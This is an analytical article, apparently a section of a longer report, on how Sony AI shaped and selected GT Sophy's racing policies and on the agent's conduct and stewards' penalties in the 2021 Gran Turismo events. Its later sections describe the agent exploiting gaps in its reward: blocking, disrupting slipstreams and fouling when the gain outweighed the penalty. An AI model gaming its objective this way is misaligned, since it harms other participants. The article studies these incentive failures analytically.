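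The reward function can also be indifferent between policies that a steward would judge very differently. Suppose the weight is 1 for the passing bonus and 20 for the any-collision penalty. Over one race, a careful policy earns 300 units of passing bonus and spends 5 steps in contact with rivals:

300 − 20 × 5 = 200

A rougher policy earns 400 units and spends 10 steps in contact:

400 − 20 × 10 = 200

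If two policies make equal progress but the second touches its rivals for twice as long, training favors neither and can drift between them.

In time trials, the team could keep the policy that had recorded the fastest lap. No single number identified the best policy for racing against people, and the researchers told Nature's referees that the best policy was usually not the last one trained.

### From thousands of policies to one

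The team saved thousands of policies during its experiments before the October event. Wurman and colleagues describe how they narrowed these down to the few that raced.

Each saved policy first drove in one test race against other AI cars, and the software recorded its lap time, its collisions and how well it kept to track limits. The software then discarded every policy that another one beat on all counts. Suppose, leaving track limits aside, that policy A laps in 194.0 seconds with two collisions, B in 193.5 seconds with four, and C in 194.2 seconds with five. The software discards C because A is both faster and cleaner. It keeps A and B because choosing between them means deciding how many collisions half a second is worth. The remaining policies are called the Pareto frontier, and people had to decide how to weigh speed against conduct when choosing among them.

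A single race is a weak test of conduct because luck plays a large part in the result. If 1,000 equally careful policies each averaged three collisions a race, and collisions occurred at random, about 50 of them would finish their test race without any. The policies that passed therefore needed further testing to show whether they were careful or just lucky.

The candidate policies next went through what the team called an n-athlon, a fixed series of tests against a common set of opponents. The tests measured lap speed and performance in situations such as starts and slipstream passes. The team combined the scores in one ranked spreadsheet. A committee studied it along with plots and videos, then picked a small group of policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved.

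The shortlisted policies then raced each other in a round-robin tournament, with several races for every pair. The committee had to cut the list first because 20 policies make 190 pairs, while eight make 28. The races used the same team scoring as the event against the champions, and the software again measured collisions. The committee used the results to choose the policies that seemed most likely to win while incurring few steward's penalties.

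Those finalists ran short races against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, and the team considered the drivers' impressions when making its final choice. This was the only stage that Wurman and colleagues describe in which the candidates raced against humans.

The team added tests as it found new faults. Sony AI reports that after the July defeat it added a test on every track to catch agents that slowed down needlessly behind a distant car. Another test recreated the pass in which GT Sophy had braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka through, and the team used it to discard policies that gave way under pressure. A fixed series of tests can check for known faults but may miss new ones.

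It is also impossible to test every policy in every situation. *RPOSST*, a later Sony AI paper, says that in *Gran Turismo 7* any combination of corner, traffic and opponent could be a reason to prefer one policy to another. It introduces a method for choosing a small set of the possible tests.

Selection has an advantage over a blame rule because the agent never trained on the committee's opinions and so could not learn to exploit gaps in them. But the early filters relied on automatic collision measures, so a policy whose fouls went undetected had a better chance of reaching the committee than one whose fouls were obvious. The filters may also have removed well-behaved policies that other cars happened to hit. Wurman and colleagues do not say whether the collision measures accounted for fault.

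It is hard to tell how much of GT Sophy's conduct came from training and how much from selection, because Sony AI does not report a comparison of selected and unselected policies from the same runs. For the experiment with different groups of training opponents, the team used the last policy from each run and skipped the hand selection, so those results reflect training alone.

### Two policies for the start at Sarthe

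The start at Sarthe made this selection particularly difficult. The race began from a standstill because the final chicane is so close to the starting line, and all eight cars accelerated together into the first chicane. An agent would lose places immediately if it avoided every risk there, but it would add to the bumping if it defended its position firmly.

Wurman and colleagues write that they tried many variations of the reward function to find a starter, a policy that would behave acceptably to the test drivers at the start of a race without giving up too many places. They do not say how the successful version differed from the others or what the test drivers had objected to. This is still the clearest published case of experts' opinions guiding changes to the reward, with the engineers varying the formula and the drivers judging whether the resulting agent was acceptable.

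In October, GT Sophy used the starter for the first 2,100 metres, only about 2 per cent of the race distance, and then switched to a slightly more competitive policy. A human driver and the GT Sophy car that had started in front still collided in the first chicane.

Using two policies let the team make a different compromise at the start than in the rest of the race. With a single set of weights, raising the contact penalty to make the agent less aggressive in the first chicane would also have made it more cautious on every later lap. Varying the weights by track location, as the engineers did when they doubled the off-course penalty in two chicanes, would not have isolated the start, because the cars pass through the first chicane on every lap but all eight arrive there together only on the first.

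Switching policies during a race was risky. Sony AI found that one car had spun at Sarthe in July because it switched from its policy for driving alone to its policy for traffic in the middle of a corner. The car had entered the corner under the faster solo policy, at a speed and position that the more conservative traffic policy could not handle. The July switch depended on how close other cars were, so it could happen almost anywhere. A switch after 2,100 metres always happens at the same place, which presumably made it easier to test.

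Immediately after the October race, the team held a friendly rematch against the same drivers and used the starter policy throughout. Wurman and colleagues report that the results were similar. This suggests that the starter policy's more acceptable conduct had not made it much slower or less skilled, and that the second policy may have been unnecessary. But one race is little evidence, as the researchers told Nature's referees about the October results. The human drivers may also have raced differently when nothing was at stake.

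### The referees' objections

One of the three referees of the team's Nature paper thought that all this human judgement weakened the result. The referee pointed out that people had apparently used their expertise in the observations, the reward function, the training situations and opponents, and the selection of the final policy, and thought this did not fit well with the idea of an agent that learns only by interacting with its environment. The referee would have been more impressed if the same set-up had worked on another task, and suggested that the paper might suit a more specialised journal.

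The researchers agreed that they had relied on human judgement. They argued that the problem required it because the goal included an imprecise idea of sportsmanship and the agent had to race people, who drive differently from the AI cars it trained with. They also concluded that people will have to be involved in building any AI system that interacts closely with humans and needs to respect social norms.

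A second referee had suggested that etiquette was just a list of forbidden collisions. The researchers replied that acceptable contact depends on context. If a list had been enough, the engineers could have written it once and left the rest to training, with much less need for committees and test drivers. The researchers also pointed out that earlier landmarks in AI, such as victories at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had not involved sportsmanship or human judges. They shortened their discussion of etiquette but did not remove it.

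The same referee thought the selection process was probably crucial to the agent's success. The referee called the first draft misleading because it gave the impression that training had converged and that the last policy trained was the one that raced. The researchers clarified the wording and added a diagram of the process, but kept the details in the methods section for lack of space.

After the revision, the second referee wrote that the changes fully addressed these concerns and recommended publication. The first referee's only remaining substantive request concerned the learning algorithm. The third referee, J. Christian Gerdes, whose research includes full-size automated race cars, described the reward functions needed for this behaviour as far from trivial.

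The Sarthe start supports the researchers' account of their own project. They already had formulas for the collisions they wanted to discourage, but they still needed test drivers to judge which version of the agent was acceptable. Their general lesson is harder to establish from one project, because success with human judgement does not show that every other approach would have failed.

### Letting language models write the reward function

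In November 2025, Ma and colleagues tested how much of this work they could automate. They used *Gran Turismo 7*, the game in which Sony AI and Polyphony Digital released GT Sophy to the public in February 2023. Five of the six authors had worked on GT Sophy.

The process starts with a written instruction, which the researchers deliberately kept vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". OpenAI's language model gpt-4o receives this instruction and a description of the data available from the game. It describes a set of reward terms in English, then writes each one as a short piece of code and proposes the weights. The software runs the code on random data and returns any errors to the model for correction.

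In each round, the language model writes ten reward functions, and the software keeps five and trains an agent with each. To save time, this training lasts about a fifth as long as GT Sophy's. A second model, gpt-4.1, then compares the agents in pairs, using pictures and driving data from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, split into 15-second clips. It describes how both agents drove in each clip, and a language model reads the descriptions and names the better agent. The ten comparisons produce a ranking.

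One of the researchers then watches the top agent and writes comments on its driving. The language model revises the terms and weights for the next round using these comments, the agent's reward function and a record of how much each term contributed during training. After four rounds, the software uses the last reward function to train new agents for the full training time.

The software chooses which five of the ten reward functions to train by checking them against earlier comparisons. If D is the number of comparisons stored so far and P the number in which a reward function favours the agent that the models preferred, its score is

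(2P − D) / D

A reward function that agrees with seven comparisons out of ten scores 0.4, and one that agrees with five scores 0, no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues found that this score reliably predicted the quality of the trained agents only after about 100 comparisons. Each of their runs had at most 30 comparisons available in its last round, so they think this step probably contributed little.

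The comparisons between finished agents were more useful. The models agreed with a human judge 74.1 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (78.5 per cent). The rate fell to 63 per cent when the models had only pictures and to 71.5 per cent when they had only driving data. The models therefore relied mainly on the driving data, whereas the people had only watched videos.

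All 200 of the reward functions that the researchers analysed had terms for progress, collisions and track limits, as GT Sophy's did. About 59 per cent also had a term that GT Sophy's lacked, a reward for overtaking without a collision. Unlike GT Sophy's passing bonus, this term would not reward the agent for shoving a car aside to pass it, provided that the check for contact covered the moment of the shove.

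### How the generated agents compared with GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times. They also tested a version that wrote only one reward function per round, and another in which a language model's description of the top agent replaced the researcher's comments. The final agents drove four-lap races at Lago Maggiore, starting from last place against 19 built-in drivers. The researchers compared them with a recent version of GT Sophy and a human player who regularly ranks among the top 5 per cent in the world.

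The researchers set one limit on total time in contact with other cars and another on time off course. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value any of them recorded. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

| | Runs within both limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | Average distance to the leading car, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
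| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The best generated agent was clearly better than GT Sophy on these measures, but a typical run did not match it. The distances also favour the generated agents because they come from the best of ten attempts.

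The human comments seem to have mattered most for conduct. With comments, the full system stayed within the limits in all ten runs. When it wrote only one reward function at a time, it did so in eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Without comments, it stayed within the limits in only three runs, although it wrote and compared as many candidates as the full system. The researchers report that the reward functions tended to diverge in performance when nobody commented on the driving. These results support a modest version of the claim the GT Sophy team had made to its referees. One person's written remarks replaced much of the engineering, but the system was much less reliable without them.

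People also did some work that is not in the table. They made sure the game's data had clear names and explanations, told the language model what counted as out of bounds, and took most of the training settings from GT Sophy. Newer language models might need less help than the two in these experiments.

Meeting the limits shows only that the generated agents behaved no worse than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy passed by definition, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Time in contact also includes collisions that other cars caused. The researchers ranked each agent's 100 test races by performance and kept only the middle half, which could have removed some races with serious crashes. The agents raced only against the game's built-in drivers, and no stewards judged them. The results therefore do not show whether the generated agents would have satisfied the test drivers who rejected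 earlier versions of GT Sophy.

The researchers also tested whether changing only the weights could fix a poor reward function. They took two reward functions from unsuccessful runs, adjusted the weights until the rewards matched those of a successful function almost perfectly on a set of recorded laps, and trained new agents with the adjusted weights. In one of the two cases, the new agent finished in better places but had more collisions than the match had led them to expect. Contact takes up only a small part of most laps, so two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on recorded driving and still penalize contact very differently.

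## Conduct in the 2021 races and the aggressive tactics that remained

Stewards ruled against both teams in each of the 2021 events. GT Sophy's results improved greatly between July and October, but the published rulings do not show that its contact with other cars became more acceptable.

### The July event

The humans won in July, 86 points to 70. GT Sophy cars finished first at Seaside and Maggiore, which put their team two points ahead before the double-points race at Sarthe. There the humans took first, second, fifth and seventh place and outscored GT Sophy 48 to 30.

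According to Sony AI, the GT Sophy cars received two collision infractions and one warning over the whole event, and the humans received one collision infraction. This was much better than the test just over a week earlier, when players at Polyphony Digital had warned that the agents would be thrown out. The agents' record was still worse than the humans', even though the July agents were timid. An agent can give way to a rival alongside and still run into the back of a car that brakes unexpectedly early. Sony AI does not describe the incidents, so it is unclear from its account whether this happened.

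### The October event

GT Sophy beat the humans by 104 points to 52 in October. Its cars came first, second, fourth and fifth at both Seaside and Maggiore, scoring 54 points to 24 over the two races. At Sarthe they came first, second, fifth and sixth, scoring 50 points to 28.

Some of the close racing was clean. Sony AI reports that two GT Sophy cars ran within inches of each other at Seaside without incident. The company also published a clip from the October event in which one car, Sophy Verte, tries to pass on the outside, drops back to avoid a possible collision, and later passes cleanly.

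Sarthe had the most incidents. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact there, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received smaller penalties for leaving the track.

Wurman and colleagues also describe a crash in the first chicane between a human driver and Sophy Orange, the GT Sophy car that had started from pole position. Sophy Orange left the track and dropped to last place, even though it was using the starter policy that the test drivers had accepted. It then moved back up through the field, took the lead from Tomoaki Yamanaka on lap 4 and won. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy* calls the crash a "wipeout" and presents the comeback as an example of the agent adapting to a tough situation.

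Wurman and colleagues do not say who caused the collision, or whether it led to one of the two penalties. The passing bonus probably did not cause it, because the designers switched the bonus off in that chicane. The starting policy may have had a different reward function, however. Different braking points are a more likely cause, since starts against humans always involved some bumping.

### How much the rulings can prove

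These counts are too small to rank the two teams' conduct. Excluding warnings and track limits, GT Sophy received two of the three reported rulings in each event. If both teams were equally likely to receive each ruling, GT Sophy would get at least two out of three half the time. The warnings are also inconclusive, because GT Sophy received the only one in July and the humans received both of those at Sarthe in October.

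GT Sophy's own rate of fouls is also uncertain. If penalties occur independently and at a steady rate, two in one race give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7 per race for the true average. That range runs from about one penalty every four races for the whole team to nearly two per race for each of its four cars.

The rulings also cannot show whether GT Sophy drove more fairly in October than in July, because the July count covers all three races and the October count covers only Sarthe. The October agents also had more opportunities to hit someone. The researchers told Nature's referees that the humans could not get away from GT Sophy in October, because it was always right behind them and looking for a chance to pass. The number of penalties per attempted pass would be a fairer measure. Outsiders could calculate it from the full footage of both events, which Gran Turismo's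 *Race Together* offers.

In its 2026 retrospective, Sony AI quotes Peter Wurman calling GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport". The rulings are consistent with this, since champions also commit fouls, but six races are too few to establish it.

### Blocking and disrupting the slipstream

Wurman and colleagues observed GT Sophy blocking other cars and disrupting the slipstream of a car behind. They list both among its tactical skills, along with several ways of passing in corners. Human racers use these tactics too, and stewards accept them within limits.

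The blocking follows directly from the reward function. The passing bonus penalizes the agent for losing ground to a rival, and no term penalizes blocking itself. If the agent moves abruptly across a rival's path and the rival backs off before the cars touch, the agent keeps its place and receives no collision penalty, even though a steward might consider the move dangerous.

Disrupting a slipstream probably increases the agent's reward for the same reason, although this is an inference from the formulas. Suppose a rival in the agent's slipstream is closing at 5 m/s and every reward term has a weight of 1. Once the rival is within 20 metres, the agent loses 5 units of passing bonus per second. If the agent turns 2 degrees off its line at 300 km/h, it moves sideways at 2.9 m/s, enough to clear the width of a car in about a second. By turning, it loses only about 0.05 units of progress per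 second and a little speed in the tyres. If the rival's closing speed then falls to 2 m/s, the agent loses 3 fewer units of passing bonus per second.

The 20-metre limit may also affect when the agent blocks. It applies to the passing bonus and also to what the agent can observe behind it, so the agent cannot detect a faster car building up speed from further back. A human who checks the mirrors can move across earlier, giving the driver behind more time to react. Wurman and colleagues do not test whether GT Sophy blocked later than humans do.

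### Passing too early

On straights, GT Sophy passed at the first opportunity, sometimes so early that the rival had room to use GT Sophy's slipstream and pass back. Wurman and colleagues call this a strategic weakness. In 100 test races at Sarthe between two GT Sophy policies, slipstream passes on straights were the most common kind, so the agent had many chances to make this mistake.

Discounting is a likely cause. Under the passing bonus, the agent loses as much reward for being passed back as it gained from the original pass, but the loss comes later and therefore counts for less. The following table compares an immediate pass after which the agent is passed back with a delayed pass after which it stays ahead. Each pass is worth 20 units when it happens, and the figures include only the passing bonus.

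| Delay | Pass now, lose the place after the delay | Wait, then pass for good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 4 seconds | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| 8 seconds | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| 15 seconds | 15.8 | 4.2 |

If the delay is longer than about 6.6 seconds, the pass the agent loses is worth more than the one it keeps. A human who cares about the finishing order would prefer to wait. The comparison leaves out any speed the cars lose by fighting for position, and that loss would make the early pass less attractive.

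The training opponents may also have contributed, since before July they rarely retook a place the agent had just gained. At Sarthe that month, Sophy Orange used Yamanaka's slipstream to pass him, and soon afterwards, on the last lap, he used its slipstream to retake the place. Better training opponents should have reduced this problem by October. Wurman and colleagues still list early passing as a weakness in the paper they revised after the October event, but they do not say in which races they saw it.

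GT Sophy also tried aggressively to pass rivals who were about to serve a penalty. A human might wait until the game slowed the rival to 100 km/h and then pass easily. Discounting again favours an immediate attempt. An easy pass worth 20 units ten seconds from now has a present value of 7, the same as an immediate attempt with a 35 per cent chance of success, ignoring the risk of a collision.

A longer time horizon might not have solved this problem. The observations that Wurman and colleagues list include other cars' positions and movements but not their pending penalties, so the agent probably had no information indicating that an easier pass was coming.

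In their reply to the referees, the researchers mention another ill-advised tactic. GT Sophy tried to pass in Sarthe's final chicane and received a penalty, although it had the skill to pass later in the race. They don't give the date or the offence. They had tried hard to discourage such passes by switching off the passing bonus there and doubling the off-course penalty. But passing a slower car would still have let the agent progress faster afterwards, which may have made the attempt worthwhile.

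### Gerdes's review of the July races

J. Christian Gerdes, the referee who works on automated race cars, studied the charts and video of the July races for his first review. He praised one slipstream pass as a perfect application of the manoeuvre. GT Sophy tried another at the end of a straight, which left it on the outside of the approaching corner, and Yamanaka defended by braking early and taking the inside. Gerdes concluded that GT Sophy had learned how to make a slipstream pass, but not necessarily when.

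He conceded that the attempt might have worked against an inexperienced driver, in which case the agent could have learned it from weak training opponents. The researchers agreed that the July opponents had been slightly worse than the human drivers. They added that the races had no tyre wear or fuel consumption, so GT Sophy lost nothing by trying and had a small chance of success. This defence leaves out the risk to the other driver. Even a hopeless attempt on the outside brings two cars close together at a corner, and the other driver may suffer if they touch.

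Gerdes also noticed that three GT Sophy cars at Seaside ran close together and fell behind the others, until one broke away after about 350 seconds. He suspected that they had slowed one another with mistimed passes. He wrote that an experienced racer would follow the car ahead to catch up with the pack, and look for a corner where a faster exit could set up a pass, rather than get into a dogfight for seventh place.

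He attributed the agents' behaviour to a passing reward judged over too short a time. The discount factor Wurman and colleagues give for the October agent fits this explanation, since it reduces a bonus 20 seconds away to 12 per cent of its value. The reward function also had no term for the team's score, so a GT Sophy car had as much reason to fight a teammate as to fight a human, even when the fight lost the team points.

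But the July agents' habit of driving too slowly behind a distant car might also explain the slow group, if the rest of the field was 40 to 80 metres ahead for part of the race. Someone would have to examine the footage or driving records to tell how much each fault contributed.

Gerdes saw no evidence of a more advanced skill, in which a driver watches how a rival takes certain corners over several laps and then prepares a pass over several turns. Changing the discount factor alone would not have produced this skill, because the agent's feed-forward network chose each action from the current observations and had no memory of how a rival had driven on the previous lap. The researchers agreed that GT Sophy could not keep track of opponents' individual weaknesses.

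The researchers disagreed with Gerdes about a corner at Maggiore where two GT Sophy cars had passed two humans. Gerdes thought that the humans had slowed each other down and that the GT Sophy cars had followed roughly their normal line. The researchers plotted the cars' paths and found that neither GT Sophy car had followed the line it took through the corner when alone. One had turned more sharply to get inside the humans at the exit, and the other had moved further out before cutting back in.

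An agent that can find a different line has less need to push a rival out of the way. In his second review, in November, Gerdes accepted that GT Sophy had learned to pass according to the situation. He also wrote that the results showed respect for the etiquette needed to drive safely with humans.

### Contact that led to penalties

The reward function explains GT Sophy's blocking better than it explains the collisions that stewards punished. Every contact reduced the agent's reward, but a foul could still be worthwhile if the expected gain in reward exceeded the penalty, especially as the penalty did not depend on what happened to the other car afterwards. The agent could also commit a foul by misjudging what a rival would do. Wurman and colleagues do not publish the critics' predictions for the punished incidents, so the cause of each is unknown.

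Warnings probably did not change how GT Sophy drove for the rest of a race. A human driver who receives one can leave more room on the remaining laps, but GT Sophy's policies did not learn during the race, and the published list of observations includes neither warnings nor penalties.

### What the human drivers said

The drivers' published comments were friendly. Takuma Miyazono said after the July event that he felt "a kind of friendly rivalry" with GT Sophy and hoped to race it again. In comments that Sony AI published, he said he completely forgot he was playing against AI, and Shotaro Ryu said AI agents will be great companions for drivers. Yamanaka said GT Sophy did original things to go faster, which made sense once he saw them, and that he could learn from it.

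Emily Jones was less comfortable, telling Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) that competing with GT Sophy made her feel a little powerless, though she found the experience impressive. In 2021 she had driven only in the time trial, where she could see a recorded "ghost" of GT Sophy's lap but could not touch its car, so she was reacting to its speed. She said she might manage its lines once but would never attempt them in a race.

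These comments suggest that the drivers enjoyed the events, but they are weak evidence about fouls, because most come from Sony AI's own publications and they concern speed, learning and enjoyment rather than particular collisions. Miyazono commented on conduct more directly after racing a later version in November 2022. Sony AI quotes him as saying that racing GT Sophy was almost like racing a human "as her driving etiquette improves", which implies that he had seen room for improvement.

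### The versions released in Gran Turismo 7

The first public version came out in February 2023 as part of a limited-time event for PlayStation 5 owners. Gamer Matters' *How's It Like Racing Against "Superhuman" AI in Gran Turismo 7* explains that players faced four cars and that the agents came in several skill levels, some of which ordinary players could beat.

Early impressions of Sophy varied, though neither of the two cited here includes a count of fouls. *Hands On with Gran Turismo Sophy*, GTPlanet's account of racing it at Spa during the World Finals, called it "a blast to drive with" and far better than the game's tedious built-in drivers. In the GTPlanet forum thread *Gran Turismo Sophy*, one player found it too aggressive and "definitely not a gentleman", but added that he might just have been too slow.

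The player's explanation is plausible. Ordinary players brake earlier and less consistently than champions, and at 200 km/h, braking 50 metres early means braking 0.9 seconds sooner than a following driver might expect. An agent that raced fairly against champions could therefore hit slower players more often, unless it had also trained against opponents like them.

In November 2022, Sony AI said it was preparing GT Sophy for *Gran Turismo 7* by training it to mimic human racing more closely, including how humans avoid penalties. It also had to make the agent beatable. The newer version that Ma and colleagues used as a baseline had a collision penalty that depended on fault, unlike the rear-end penalty of 2021. The stewards' 2021 rulings therefore may not apply to the released versions, which might drive more fairly or less fairly than the 2021 agent.

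GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* reported in July 2023 that, after the limited-time event, the team evaluated the data it had collected. According to Sony AI, a later release, GT Sophy 2.1, lets players modify the agent's car and set its rates of tyre wear and fuel consumption. When tyre wear and fuel consumption are switched on, a hopeless attempt to pass can use up tyres and fuel that the agent needs later. Whether the agent attempts fewer such passes would depend on whether its training made this drawback apparent.

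Sony AI has also demonstrated a version that a human can direct during a race. Angel Inostroza, who tried it, told GTPlanet that the agent's emoticons became more important when he was deciding which commands to send. Polyphony Digital designed the emoticons to respond to particular racing situations. Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said they help other players tell what kind of "aggressive mode" the agent is in and how close it seems to be to the cars around it.
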